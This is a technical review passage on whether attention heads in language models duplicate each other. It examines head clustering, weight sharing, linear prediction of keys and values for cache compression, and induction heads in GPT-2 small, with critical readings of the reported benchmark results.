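|---|---|---|
| Intact | 47.5 | 79.8 |
| Shared queries and keys | 47.0 | 77.8 |
| Shared queries, keys and values | 41.3 | 61.9 |

PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. Sharing the values removed more than half of the model's remaining advantage over guessing. The simplest reading is that heads with matching attention were moving different information. (*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* studies keys and values separately too, using regression.)

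One problem with this reading is that even true duplicates can encode their values in different coordinates, in which case passing one head's values through the other's output matrix would give nonsense. Agarwal and colleagues describe reusing the value vector and don't mention adjusting the output matrix. If they didn't adjust it, some of the damage could come from mismatched coordinates. Copying the representative's complete output, $h_i^{\,a}$, would avoid the problem.

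Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models*, copied weights between heads in different layers. They had found that some pairs of heads had attention patterns with a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99, while the most similar pairs of whole layers reached about 0.90. The pairs of heads with the most similar query and key weights also tended to have similar attention patterns on all three datasets they tried.

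The DirectShare method joins each head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into one vector. For every head from the second layer onward, it finds the head in any earlier layer whose vector has the highest cosine similarity. It then ranks these matches and, starting with the best, makes both heads use the same $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ until it has shared the desired fraction of the attention parameters. This saves memory for weights but no attention computation, because the two heads receive different inputs from the residual stream and must each compute their own pattern.

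A second method, PostShare, trains the model briefly on Wikipedia with a penalty that pulls the chosen weights together before sharing them. Here are some of the results for Llama2-7B:

| Benchmark | Intact | DirectShare, 10% | DirectShare, 30% | PostShare, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.7 | 43.4 | 26.5 | 33.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 70.7 | 67.7 | 54.4 | 66.6 |
| RACE-middle (reading) | 33.2 | 28.3 | 21.5 | 29.8 |

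MMLU questions have four options, so at 30% the model was hardly better than guessing. At 10% the damage was modest, and smaller than the damage from two pruning methods that removed the same number of attention parameters and scored 38.1 and 28.2 on MMLU. So for the closest matches, replacing a head's weights with those of a similar head works better than removing them, but close matches seem to run out quickly.

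Cao and colleagues also report that the model kept 99.5% of its performance on five reasoning benchmarks with 30% of the parameters shared. But before any sharing, the model scored 33.0% on CMNLI, which has three possible answers, and 49.8% on RTE, which has two. Those scores are no better than chance, so sharing parameters could hardly lower them.

In another experiment, on the model Baichuan2-7B, choosing the donor for $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ separately did clearly worse than taking all three from one head, as one would expect, since queries only work with keys in the same coordinates. A coordinate mismatch also affects DirectShare itself, because it copies $W_V$ but leaves each head's $W_O$ in place.

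### Agreeing on the important tokens

*ProxyAttn*, from the Harbin Institute of Technology and Baidu, uses a single proxy for the 32 heads in a Llama layer. Unlike CHAI's representative, the proxy only selects the parts of the text where the other heads compute attention, and each head then calculates its own weights for the tokens there.

The method divides the attention pattern into square blocks and skips most of them. It averages the queries and, separately, the keys of all the heads in a group, then computes one attention pattern from the averages. Each block's score is the highest weight in it. Each head computes attention only in the top-scoring blocks, and heads that spread their attention more widely get more blocks. The method estimates this spread by counting the blocks a head needs to cover 90% or 95% of the attention from the last part of the text. It skips blocks only while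 the model processes the prompt and uses full attention during generation.

On RULER, a set of tests with texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, unmodified Llama 3.1 8B averaged 89.5. With the proxy, it scored 90.2 while skipping 69% of the attention table and 89.4 while skipping 80%. Qwen2.5-7B went from 87.9 to 87.3 with 61% skipped. Scores may drop more in larger models. Using a single proxy for the 64 heads in a layer of Llama 3.1 70B lowered the score from 65.0 to 62.2.

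*ProxyAttn* suggests that Qwen's need for about four proxies may be related to the model's grouped-query attention, in which seven query heads share each key head. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and four key heads per layer, so four proxies amount to one per key head. The Qwen result then shows agreement only among heads that share keys by design.

Averaging also suits heads that share keys, because multiplying their average query by the shared key gives exactly the average of their scores. If the keys differ, averaging both queries and keys mixes one head's queries with another's keys. Surprisingly, averaging still works for Llama, where all eight key heads in each layer share one proxy.

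Heads seem to concentrate their attention on the same tokens. On a text of about 8,000 tokens, *ProxyAttn* took the 1,024 tokens that one Llama head attended to most and added up the attention another head gave them. A head with evenly spread attention would give them about an eighth of its total. The totals were very high in every layer examined except the first. Considerable overlap remained after removing the tokens at the start of the text that act as attention sinks and rescaling the remaining attention, so sinks can't explain all of the overlap.

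But heads differ in how many tokens they need. Giving every head the same number of blocks lowered accuracy further as the method skipped more of the table.

*Kascade* (2025), another method for processing long texts faster, had similar results. Neighboring layers have strongly correlated sets of important tokens, but sharing full attention weights between layers lowered accuracy. *Kascade* also does better with a separate list of top tokens for each key head than with one list for all of them. Results from both methods show that the important tokens are fairly similar across heads, but the weights on those tokens are less similar.

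### Models that train with shared attention

A different way to test for redundancy is to build the sharing in before training. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, began by comparing heads across layers. They scored the similarity of two patterns as

$$S(A, A') = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left|A_{ij} - A'_{ij}\right|$$

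where $n$ is the number of rows. This is the share of attention that the two heads place on the same tokens. The rows (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) score 0.9.

Heads in different layers have no natural pairing, so the researchers averaged each head's similarity to every head in another layer over 10,000 examples and kept the best match. Adjacent layers were the most similar. In a BERT model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the best-matched head scored around 0.8 against the previous layer, the fifth-worst around 0.6, and the worst below 0.5.

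Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that most heads compute attention similar to the previous layer's. That conclusion is generous, because two heads with a similarity score of 0.6 still place 40% of their attention differently, and each score is the highest among 16 candidates.

Their control experiment is more convincing. They trained one six-layer model on Wikipedia and another on random data, then measured each on both kinds of data. The Wikipedia model had more similar heads even on random data. Bian and colleagues likewise found that BERT's redundancy matrix changed little on random tokens. Both results suggest that the similarity comes from what the model learned in training, not from the transformer design alone.

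In the Reuse Transformer, some heads copy an attention pattern from the previous layer instead of computing queries and keys, but they still compute their own values. In one version of BERT-base, all 12 heads do this in six consecutive layers, so layers 2 to 7 use the patterns of layer 1. The model is trained with this copying from the start.

| Model | Measure | Standard | Attention reused in six layers |
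|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Masked-word accuracy | 68.91 | 68.97 |
| BERT-base | MNLI | 85.32 | 85.27 |
| BERT-base | SQuAD 2.0 | 79.53 | 78.74 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 84.51 | 83.55 |

Reuse cut computation by about 10% in both BERT and the vision transformer. BERT's scores barely changed, and even without reuse its SQuAD score varied by about 0.7 between runs. The vision transformer lost a point, although its layers had scored as more similar to each other than BERT's. So the similarity score was a poor predictor of how much performance a model would lose from reuse.

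These results show that a transformer can learn its tasks with far fewer distinct attention patterns than usual, but not that a normally trained BERT contains duplicates. A model trained with reuse can learn patterns in layer 1 that suit seven layers at once and adjust its values and feed-forward layers to match, whereas normal training doesn't require this.

Pruning experiments on image models have a similar limitation. In *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 images to cluster the heads of DINOv2, an image model from Meta. The model has a class token that summarizes the image. For each image and head, they applied a softmax to this token's attention scores and kept the highest weight on any patch of the image. They then correlated these peaks across images for every pair of heads and used the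 correlations to cluster the heads.

This measure ignores where attention peaks. Two heads that attend to opposite corners of every image will correlate perfectly if their attention is equally sharp, so the clusters are weaker evidence of duplication than CHAI's, which are at least based on comparing weights token by token.

With two clusters, the smaller model's 72 heads split roughly into those in the first eight layers and those in the last four, but some heads in the last four layers were grouped with the early ones. Książek and colleagues take this as a sign that similar heads recur at different depths.

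They removed heads by training a score for each one while gradually silencing all but a chosen number, then continued training with the heads that remained. In almost every experiment, they froze the attention weights and trained other parts of the network. After training to imitate the original model, the larger model's ImageNet accuracy was 80.6% with 24 heads and 73.0% with six, down from 84.1% with all 144.

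Freezing the attention weights makes this experiment a little cleaner than the BERT pruning one, because the surviving heads couldn't learn new queries, keys or values. But the feed-forward layers could compensate. The researchers also didn't use the clusters to choose which heads to remove, and they never substituted one head for another within a cluster. The experiment shows that image classification can work with few heads, but not whether the clustered heads are interchangeable.

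### Clusters that change with the prompt

CHAI beat the static clusters in all 15 comparisons in the table above. The two versions use the same number of clusters per layer and differ only in whether each request gets its own clusters, so the consistent gap is good evidence that which heads match depends on the text. Agarwal and colleagues saw the same dependence in the correlations, which looked different for a single C4 sample than for the average over 1,024 samples.

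Five tokens is very little to base a clustering on. Benchmark prompts may also open with the same words for every question, in which case the clusters would adapt more to the benchmark's format than to the individual question. They would still depend on the input, but less than the method's design implies.

Some of the variation occurs within a text. *SparseLoRA* (2025) shows three heads over the last nine tokens of one sample. At the final token, one head spreads its attention evenly and looks dispensable, while the other two focus on particular tokens. But the same head can be unimportant for one token and critical for another. Two heads with similar attention at the end of a prompt might therefore differ a few words earlier, and a method that fixes its clusters at the fifth token can't adjust to such changes.

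On the other hand, some properties of heads are very stable. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) sorted the heads of two Qwen3-30B models into retrieval heads and local heads. The heads' retrieval scores stayed highly consistent across documents, so one long text was enough to sort them. This is compatible with CHAI, because a head can always be a retrieval head while whether it retrieves the same things as its neighbor depends on the document.

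The clusters in DINOv2 had the same mixture of stable and unstable features. The last few layers remained separate on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, another image collection. But when Książek and colleagues divided the larger model's heads into three clusters, the third contained heads from the last three layers on CIFAR-100 and heads scattered through the whole network on ImageNet. Two of the four-cluster groupings had silhouette scores of 0.097 and 0.078, so the average head was hardly closer to its own cluster than to the next one. When clusters are this poorly separated, a small change in the data can move a head between them, so some changes in membership may reflect poor clusters more than real changes in what heads do. The same could be true of CHAI, since k-means assigns every head to a cluster even if it fits none of them well.

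Averaging over many texts can hide this kind of variation. Suppose two heads have identical attention on half of all prompts and attend to entirely different tokens on the other half. Their average Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.5. Two heads that differ moderately on every prompt can have the same average, and the redundancy matrix that Bian and colleagues computed for BERT would give both pairs the same entry. But the first pair could share one attention pattern on half of the prompts without any error, while sharing would introduce some error on every prompt for the second pair.

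## The view that heads share keys but keep separate values

In CHAI, heads could reuse each other's attention with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when they reused values too. This suggests that many heads have much the same information in their keys but different information in their values. The most direct evidence for this comes from *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models*, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Santa Clara University published in March 2026. They allowed a linear map between heads, so their results aren't affected by the mismatched coordinates that may have distorted CHAI's test of the values.

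### Predicting one head's vectors from another's

Write $y_i$ for the key of a target head at token $i$, and $z_i$ for the key of a reference head at the same token. Ordinary least squares finds the matrix $C$ and the constant vector $c$ that make the total squared error of the prediction $C z_i + c$ as small as possible. The quality of the fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - C z_i - c \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y \rVert^2}$$

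where $\bar y$ is the target's average key. An exact prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than $\bar y$ scores 0. Suppose keys were single numbers, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the reference and 2, 3, 5 and 6 for the target. The best line is $1.4z + 0.5$. Its squared errors add up to 0.2, the target's squared deviations from its average add up to 10, and $R^2$ is 0.98.

To use several reference heads, one joins their key vectors end to end and fits a single larger map. With five heads of width 128, the map turns 640 numbers into 128. The same procedure works for queries and values.

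Because $R^2$ is based on squared errors, it can make a fit look closer than it is. At $R^2 = 0.76$, the squared error is 24% of the target's squared deviation from its mean, so the typical error is about half the typical deviation ($\sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.49$).

### How well heads predict each other

The researchers studied Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon3-10B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-32B, using the first three for the main analysis. They ran 150 sequences of about 200 tokens from C4 through each model, which gave about 30,000 tokens for the regressions. They fitted a separate regression for each pair of target and reference heads, with the reference in the same layer as the target or an earlier one. For each target, they then fitted a joint regression on the highest-scoring references.

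For keys in Llama-3.1 8B, 75% of the pairs had an $R^2$ above 0.5, and the median was 0.57. The mean rose to 0.71 with three references and to 0.76 with five. With five, more than three quarters of the heads scored above 0.72. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the median with five references was about 0.85.

The pairwise figures are less certain than the joint ones. Elsewhere in the paper, the median for the trained Llama model is about 0.50, but a breakdown by distance gives a mean of only 0.29 for heads up to two layers apart and 0.26 for heads further apart. These numbers may describe different sets of pairs, though the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

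Overfitting is probably a minor problem. Fitting 640 unrelated numbers to 30,000 independent tokens would give an $R^2$ of about 0.02. But neighboring tokens aren't independent, and the researchers chose the best references by their scores on the same text, so overfitting inflates $R^2$ by somewhat more than that.

The key results for Llama-3.1 8B also depend on what counts as a head. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes, and each layer of the 8B model has 32 query heads but only eight key-value heads. The researchers describe each head as having its own keys and don't say how they counted. If they had counted all 32, every head would have had three peers with identical keys and could have been predicted perfectly from them. The mean was 0.76, so the key results must refer to the eight distinct key heads. This makes "five reference heads" less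 impressive, because each key head has only seven peers in its layer. The problem doesn't affect OLMo-2-7B, where each of the 32 heads in a layer has its own keys.

### What changes during training

In a Llama-3.1 8B network with random weights, the average pairwise $R^2$ for keys was below 0.05, and fewer than 5% of pairs exceeded 0.10. Across the released intermediate versions of OLMo-2, predictability within layers rose steadily from 1 billion training tokens to about 4 trillion.

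At the start of training, almost every head's best predictor was in a different layer from the head. By 50,000 to 100,000 steps, most were in the same layer, and this remained true until the end of training.

The starting point is roughly what chance would produce. OLMo-2-7B has 32 layers, so an average head has 31 candidates in its own layer and about 500 in earlier ones. If every candidate were equally likely to be the best predictor, about one head in eight would have its best predictor in its own layer. The later majority is far above this. But heads in the same layer read the same residual stream vector, while heads in other layers read one that the layers in between have changed. The shift might therefore mean only that training makes the layers change the stream more.

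Keys and values can also be partly predicted across layers. In *Cache Me If You Must*, Shutova, Malinovskii and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps from all the keys of one layer to those of the next in Llama-3.2-3B and tested them on held-out text. The error was about as small as that of two-bit quantization, which stores each number with two binary digits and typically captures 89% of the variance. Values were harder to predict, though the previous layer's values still explained more than half of the variance. The March 2026 researchers were surprised that heads in different layers could be predicted from each other, because nonlinear operations come between them. Shutova and colleagues explain that each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighboring layers read nearly the same vectors.

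### The overlap dimension

The researchers also looked for shared structure in the weights. If two heads' key matrices read some of the same directions in the residual stream, the rank of the joint matrix is lower than the two ranks added together. The overlap dimension of a layer with $H$ heads is this shortfall:

$$\mathrm{OD} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{rank}(W_{K,h}) - \mathrm{rank}\big([W_{K,1}, \dots, W_{K,H}]\big)$$

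where the square brackets mean that the matrices are joined so that the last term counts all the directions the heads read together. Two heads that each read two directions in a three-dimensional space have an overlap dimension of at least $4 - 3 = 1$.

In OLMo-2, the overlap dimension was below 5 for keys, queries and values after 100 training steps. It then grew fastest for keys, rising steeply late in training. It grew more slowly for queries and stayed almost flat for values. This is the paper's main evidence that training makes heads share keys but not values, and it has the advantage of not depending on any text.

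A flat overlap dimension doesn't show that the value matrices are "nearly orthogonal", as the researchers describe them. Suppose two heads each read a single direction, with an angle of 10 degrees between the directions. The directions are linearly independent, so the overlap dimension is 0, but if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, one head's values predict the other's with $R^2 = \cos^2 10° \approx 0.97$. In all three models of the main analysis, values do become more predictable as reference heads are added. The overlap dimension also depends on a numerical threshold that the paper doesn't state. Trained matrices almost never share a direction exactly, and software calculates rank by treating singular values below the threshold as zero.

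### What random heads would score

The researchers prove a mathematical counterpart to the low scores in untrained networks. Let $m$ be the width of the residual stream and $k \le m/2$ the width of a head. Let $A$ and $B$ be two random $m$ by $k$ key matrices with independent standard normal entries, and let the input $x$ also be standard normal, so it has no preferred direction. Then, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-c_1 m}$ for some constant $c_1 > 0$, even the best linear map from the first head's key to the second's has an expected squared error of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}k(m-k)$.

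They also give the bound as $\tfrac{1}{2}mk$ and mistakenly call the two forms equivalent, but $\tfrac{1}{2}mk$ is larger and the proof supports only the smaller form. The theorem is also weaker than it sounds. The second head's key has a total variance of about $mk$, so the bound rules out only an $R^2$ above roughly $(m+k)/2m$. For Llama-3.1 8B, where $m = 4096$ and $k = 128$, this threshold is 0.52.

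The expected value itself is much lower, and one can derive it in a few steps:

1. For isotropic inputs, the expected squared error of a map $C$ is the sum of the squared entries of $AC - B$.
2. The best $C$ projects each column of $B$ onto the subspace that the columns of $A$ span. The error is the part of $B$ outside that subspace.
3. With $N$ reference heads, the subspace has $Nk$ of the $m$ dimensions. A random column of $B$ has on average a share $Nk/m$ of its squared length inside it.
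4. So $R^2$ is about $Nk/m$.

For one reference head in Llama this gives 0.03, in line with the measured average below 0.05. For five heads it gives $640/4096 \approx 0.16$, but the measured value in the trained model is 0.76. The baseline depends on the widths of the heads and the stream. Five heads of width 256 in a stream of width 3,072 would reach 0.42 by chance, so scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

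However, the inputs of a trained model are far from isotropic. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) collected residual stream vectors from six models, including Llama-3.1 8B, on short prompts with five worked examples each. Thirty principal components explained 40% to 90% of the variance. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the output a single Llama layer adds to the stream is concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

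This matters because a head with random weights takes 128 different mixtures of the stream's coordinates. If 30 directions carry most of the variance, 128 mixtures are enough to recover them fairly well. Another random head also consists mostly of those 30 directions, so the first head can predict it. (Randomized matrix algorithms rely on the same fact. As *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (2016) explains, a random reduction of a matrix keeps its dominant structure if the matrix has low-rank structure to begin with.)

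The size of the effect can be estimated. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the stream along its $i$-th principal component, a standard approximation for random projections gives

$$R^2 \approx \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \sum_i \lambda_i \, \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \mu}, \qquad \text{where } \mu \text{ solves } \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \mu} = Nk$$

The fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\mu)$ is the share of component $i$ that the reference heads recover. When all the variances are equal, the formula reduces to $Nk/m$. Here are the results for Llama's dimensions when 30 components carry a given share of the variance and the rest is spread evenly:

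| Share of variance in 30 components | One random reference head | Five random reference heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (isotropic) | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The measured values, 0.57 for the median pair and 0.76 for five references, lie between the last two rows. So heads whose key matrices have nothing in common could produce scores like these if the stream is concentrated enough. It is unclear whether the stream is that concentrated on C4. Lee and Vijayan used repetitive prompts and pooled all layers, and both choices probably affect the share.

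The paper has no control that separates learned key sharing from the effect of the activations. Its untrained network differs from the trained one in its activations as well as its key matrices, and the theorem assumes isotropic inputs. A better control would pass the trained model's activations through random key matrices of the same size, and attribute to learned sharing only the $R^2$ above what those matrices produce.

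Concentrated activations can't explain everything, though, because the overlap dimension depends only on the weights. Keys and values also read the same residual stream, so random key and value matrices would be equally predictable. Any consistent gap in predictability between keys and values must reflect something the model learned, such as key matrices that favor the high-variance directions or read the same directions as each other.

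### Rebuilding half of the cache

The researchers tested whether these predictions are good enough for the model to use. They used the pairwise scores to divide the heads evenly into references and targets, and searched for the highest threshold at which every target still had enough references scoring above it. The model then cached keys and values only for the references and rebuilt those of the targets with stored linear maps, which halved the cache. The table gives accuracy in percent.

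| Model | Version | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | MMLU STEM | GPQA | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Intact | 39.2 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 40.6 | 73.2 | 63.6 |
| | Half rebuilt | 40.0 | 77.0 | 74.2 | 31.9 | 67.2 | 58.1 |
| Falcon3-10B | Intact | 37.1 | 81.0 | 68.5 | 34.8 | 71.2 | 58.5 |
| | Half rebuilt | 35.0 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 27.7 | 71.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Intact | 37.1 | 79.3 | 58.7 | 29.7 | 73.9 | 55.7 |
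| | Half rebuilt | 30.4 | 66.5 | 44.5 | 26.3 | 61.4 | 45.8 |

The average losses are 5.5, 4.5 and 9.9 points. The models still work, so the rebuilt vectors aren't just noise, but these losses are large for a method meant to save memory. Llama lost the most, although the paper's headline $R^2$ of 0.76 came from its keys. On Winogrande, where guessing scores 50% because each question has two possible answers, Llama lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

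### Are values harder to rebuild than keys?

To separate the effects of keys and values, the researchers rebuilt half of the keys, half of the values, or both in instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, leaving the rest of the cache intact. The average score on six math tests fell from 36.8% to 34.8% with rebuilt keys, 32.5% with rebuilt values, and 30.0% with both. They concluded that keys are much safer to predict, as expected from the overlap dimension.

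Their full results are less one-sided. They fitted the maps on math problems (GSM8K), programming problems (HumanEval) or psychology questions, then tested each set of maps on math, programming and "other subjects". The other subjects are the computer science, law, health and psychology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

| Tested on | Maps fitted on | Keys rebuilt | Values rebuilt |
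|---|---|---|---|
| Math (intact 36.8) | Math | 34.8 | 32.5 |
| | Programming | 34.9 | 30.5 |
| | Psychology | 33.8 | 31.5 |
| Programming (intact 58.4) | Math | 51.8 | 42.7 |
| | Programming | 45.7 | 49.4 |
| | Psychology | 46.3 | 35.4 |
| Other subjects (intact 41.7) | Math | 40.6 | 37.3 |
| | Programming | 40.5 | 35.9 |
| | Psychology | 40.0 | 41.2 |

Rebuilt keys do better than rebuilt values in seven of the nine rows. In the two rows where values do better, the researchers had fitted the maps on text close to the test. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a difference of 3.7 points there is about six problems. Still, the most consistent pattern is that maps between values work poorly on text unlike what they were fitted on, while maps between keys carry over. This fits the researchers' suggestion that values are more task-specific, but it doesn't show that values are always harder to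 predict.

How well keys or values can be predicted also depends on what they are predicted from. In *LowRAM*, Delgado, Hazard and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the keys and values of Mistral-7B either from the previous layer or from each other within the same layer, with the same memory budget each time. They used small neural networks fitted to the text at hand and stored exact corrections for the tokens with the largest errors. Rebuilt values generally preserved more performance than rebuilt keys, and rebuilding each head's values from its own keys worked best.

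That is the opposite asymmetry, but the two results are compatible. A head's key and value are both linear functions of the same residual stream vector, so if the key matrix were square and invertible, the key would determine the value exactly. In practice the key matrix is too narrow and loses some information. Still, a value can be fairly easy to predict from its own head's key and hard to predict from other heads' values. If so, "separate values" means only that heads don't duplicate each other's values, not that the values contain information missing from the keys.

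Building one kind of sharing into a model doesn't show which part heads need to keep separate. *Rodimus* (2024) proposes a single key for all the heads in a layer, with separate values, and describes this as lossless. But a single key of ordinary width can reproduce every head's attention only if all the key matrices read the same subspace, and in OLMo-2 those subspaces overlap only partly.

In *Grouped Value Attention*, Tripathi, Kumar and Khan (2026) do the reverse. Groups of query heads share values, and a learned linear map turns the shared value into a different key for each head, with a small extra key for position. They trained models of about 350 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. Averaged over five tasks and three runs, the design scored 44.35%, against 44.36% for grouped-query attention, and its cache was a little over half the size. Using the value itself as the key failed,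 and training loss stayed above the baseline throughout. In models this small, separate keys with shared values work about as well as sharing both. But these results, like those from models trained with reused attention, can't show what heads share in a model trained without the constraint.

### Why predictable heads needn't be duplicates

A linear map can perfectly predict one head's keys from another's even when the two heads have very different attention patterns. Suppose one head gives "cat" the key $(1,0)$ and "the" the key $(0,1)$, while another gives "cat" $(0,1)$ and "the" $(1,0)$. A map that swaps the two coordinates predicts the second head's keys from the first's with $R^2 = 1$. If both heads have the query $(3,0)$, and we leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the first puts 95% of its attention on "cat" and the second puts 95% on "the", so neither can replace the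 other. We can compute the second head's keys from the first's, but we still need the second head's own query and attention pattern.

For the same reason, rebuilding keys saves memory but not attention computation. CHAI saves both, but it demands much closer agreement between heads.

Being able to predict a head's keys from several other heads is even weaker evidence of duplication. If a head reads five groups of directions and each of five reference heads reads a different one, the five together predict its keys exactly, although none of them resembles it closely. The head is redundant in that its keys contain nothing new, but no single head could replace it.

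Finally, $R^2$ gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, and these may not be the ones the model uses. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small, yet removing the variation along both did not worsen the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions, which hold 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of next-token prediction error) from 29 to 269. These are residual stream vectors, not keys, but the same problem can arise with keys. The harm done by an error in a key depends on how heavily the queries weight its direction as well as on its size, so a small error can do more harm than a large one. Delgado and colleagues also found that reconstructions with similar errors led to very different performance in Mistral-7B.

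## The view that look-alike heads do different work

Researchers who think look-alike heads do different work argue that cosines, distances and $R^2$ scores averaged over many tokens hide the differences that matter. Two heads can behave alike on most tokens, or pass the same standard test, and still differ on the few tokens where they affect the prediction. The clearest example is a pair of induction heads, because researchers know what these heads compute and can write texts on which the two behave differently.

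### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Marta Okoye" and the word "Marta" comes up again, the head makes "Okoye" more likely as the next token (treating each name as one token). Olsson and colleagues write the rule as A B … A → B, where A and B can be any tokens. It takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The residual stream at "Okoye" now contains the information that "Marta" came just before.
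2. At the second "Marta", the induction head's query matches the keys of tokens that follow a "Marta", so it attends to "Okoye".
3. The head's OV matrix turns what it reads there into an output that raises the score of "Okoye".

A one-layer model can't do this, because the second head needs the first one's output. The rule doesn't depend on memorized word pairs, so it works on sequences that weren't in the training data.

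Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and must make that token more likely to be predicted next. Using random tokens excludes heads that only attend to words that would be plausible next. The usual induction score is the average attention a head gives to the correct earlier token. Scores form a continuum, but a clear group of heads scores far above chance, and a model usually has several of them. If these heads all do the same thing, most of them are redundant.

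But the test distinguishes them poorly. Suppose a block of 50 random tokens appears twice. In the second copy, 49 tokens have a continuation to predict. At the first, only one token matches the earlier copy, but at the other 48, two or more in a row match. A head that needs a long match will therefore score about as well as a head that needs only one token.

### Two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small

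GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, called 5.1 and 5.5 (layers and heads are numbered from 0). In 2024, interpretability researchers trying to describe all 144 heads in the model found that these two respond to different things.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. People can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it. For each layer, the researchers joined the 12 heads' weighted sums of values into one vector of 768 numbers and trained an autoencoder on these vectors. Each feature then has a block of 64 numbers for each head, and the norm of that block estimates how strongly the head writes the feature. For each head, they examined the ten features whose blocks had the largest norms.

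Some of head 5.1's top features fired only when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. One of them promoted a hyphen, and in its strongest example four tokens matched. Head 5.5 also had a feature that promoted a hyphen, but in most of its examples only the preceding token matched. This suggested that 5.1, unlike 5.5, needs a long matching prefix.

The researchers then tested the idea in four ways that don't rely on the autoencoders.

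- They made random sequences that repeat with matching prefixes of different lengths. Both heads' induction scores rose with length, but the score of 5.1 jumped once the prefix reached two tokens.
- They measured how much each head's output directly adds to the score of the correct next token, leaving out any effect through later layers. For 5.1 this also jumped at two tokens, while for 5.5 it stayed about the same at every length.
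- They sampled ordinary text and kept the places where a head attended to something other than the start of the text. Head 5.1 was mostly continuing long matches, and 5.5 was mostly continuing matches of one token.
- They took long matches from ordinary text and changed the earlier tokens so that only one still matched. The average induction score of 5.1 fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05, while the other head kept a score of about 0.45.

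The published sentence about this last test attributes both results to head 5.1, but the 0.45 belongs to head 5.5. The repeated label must be a mistake, since the sentence contrasts two heads and one head can't end with both scores.

The corruption test is the strongest of the four because it uses ordinary text and changes only the length of the match. The natural explanation for the different results is therefore that the heads respond to different things.

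When a long prefix matches, heads 5.1 and 5.5 attend to the same token, so either could use the other's attention. When only one token matches, 5.5 still attends to the continuation and 5.1 mostly doesn't. Head 5.1 would therefore lose its selectivity if it used 5.5's attention, and 5.5 would miss the short matches if it used 5.1's.

Selectivity could well be useful, because a longer match is better evidence that a sequence will repeat. Many different words follow "the", but "the Supreme" is usually followed by "Court". With two heads, the model can favor the continuation a little after a short match and more strongly after a long one. None of the four tests checks this, because they measure what the heads attend to and write, not how much worse the model performs without one of them.

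The researchers also saw signs of both kinds of induction head in GPT-2 medium, and earlier work had found similar long-prefix behavior in a two-layer model.

### Heads with several jobs

The researchers also used the feature lists to estimate how many heads do more than one thing. For 14 of the 144 heads, all ten top features were related. In head 8.1, for example, they all copy prepositions such as "with" and "from" from earlier in the text. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, and four had features in exactly two groups. The researchers concluded that more than 90% of the heads do at least two jobs.

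That figure counts every head except the 14. It falls to 85% if the eight heads with minor exceptions count as having one job. The figure also depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of a text and promote words related to it. The researchers counted this as several jobs because some of the topics were unrelated, but they thought it could also be one general context job.

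Other limits could push the estimate up or down:

- Ten features is a small sample. A head whose ten strongest features are related may do something else with weaker ones, so the share of heads with several jobs could be higher.
- The length of a feature's block is only a proxy for how much a head contributes. A more expensive measure usually gave a similar ranking, but not for the top features of head 8.5.
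- The researchers spent little time on each head, and some of the labels are probably wrong.
- They chose features that depend mostly on one head, which leaves out anything several heads do together.

The researchers checked one head, 10.2, more directly. Its top features included copying whole numbers and completing web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task, set the output of each layer 10 head to zero in turn, and measured how much worse the predictions became. On both tasks, removing 10.2 clearly worsened the predictions more than removing any other head in the layer. Similar checks on ordinary text gave less clear results for other heads, partly because the first descriptions of what those heads do were too broad.

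So there is good evidence that some heads have several jobs, and the 90% is a rough estimate. This is a problem for any single similarity score, because, as with BERT's direct-object and determiner heads, a job that rarely comes up hardly affects the average. Suppose tokens fall into types, such as "a long match to continue" or "nothing to continue". If $p_t$ is the share of tokens of type $t$ and $S_t$ is the two heads' average similarity on them, the overall score is

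$$\bar S = \sum_t p_t S_t$$

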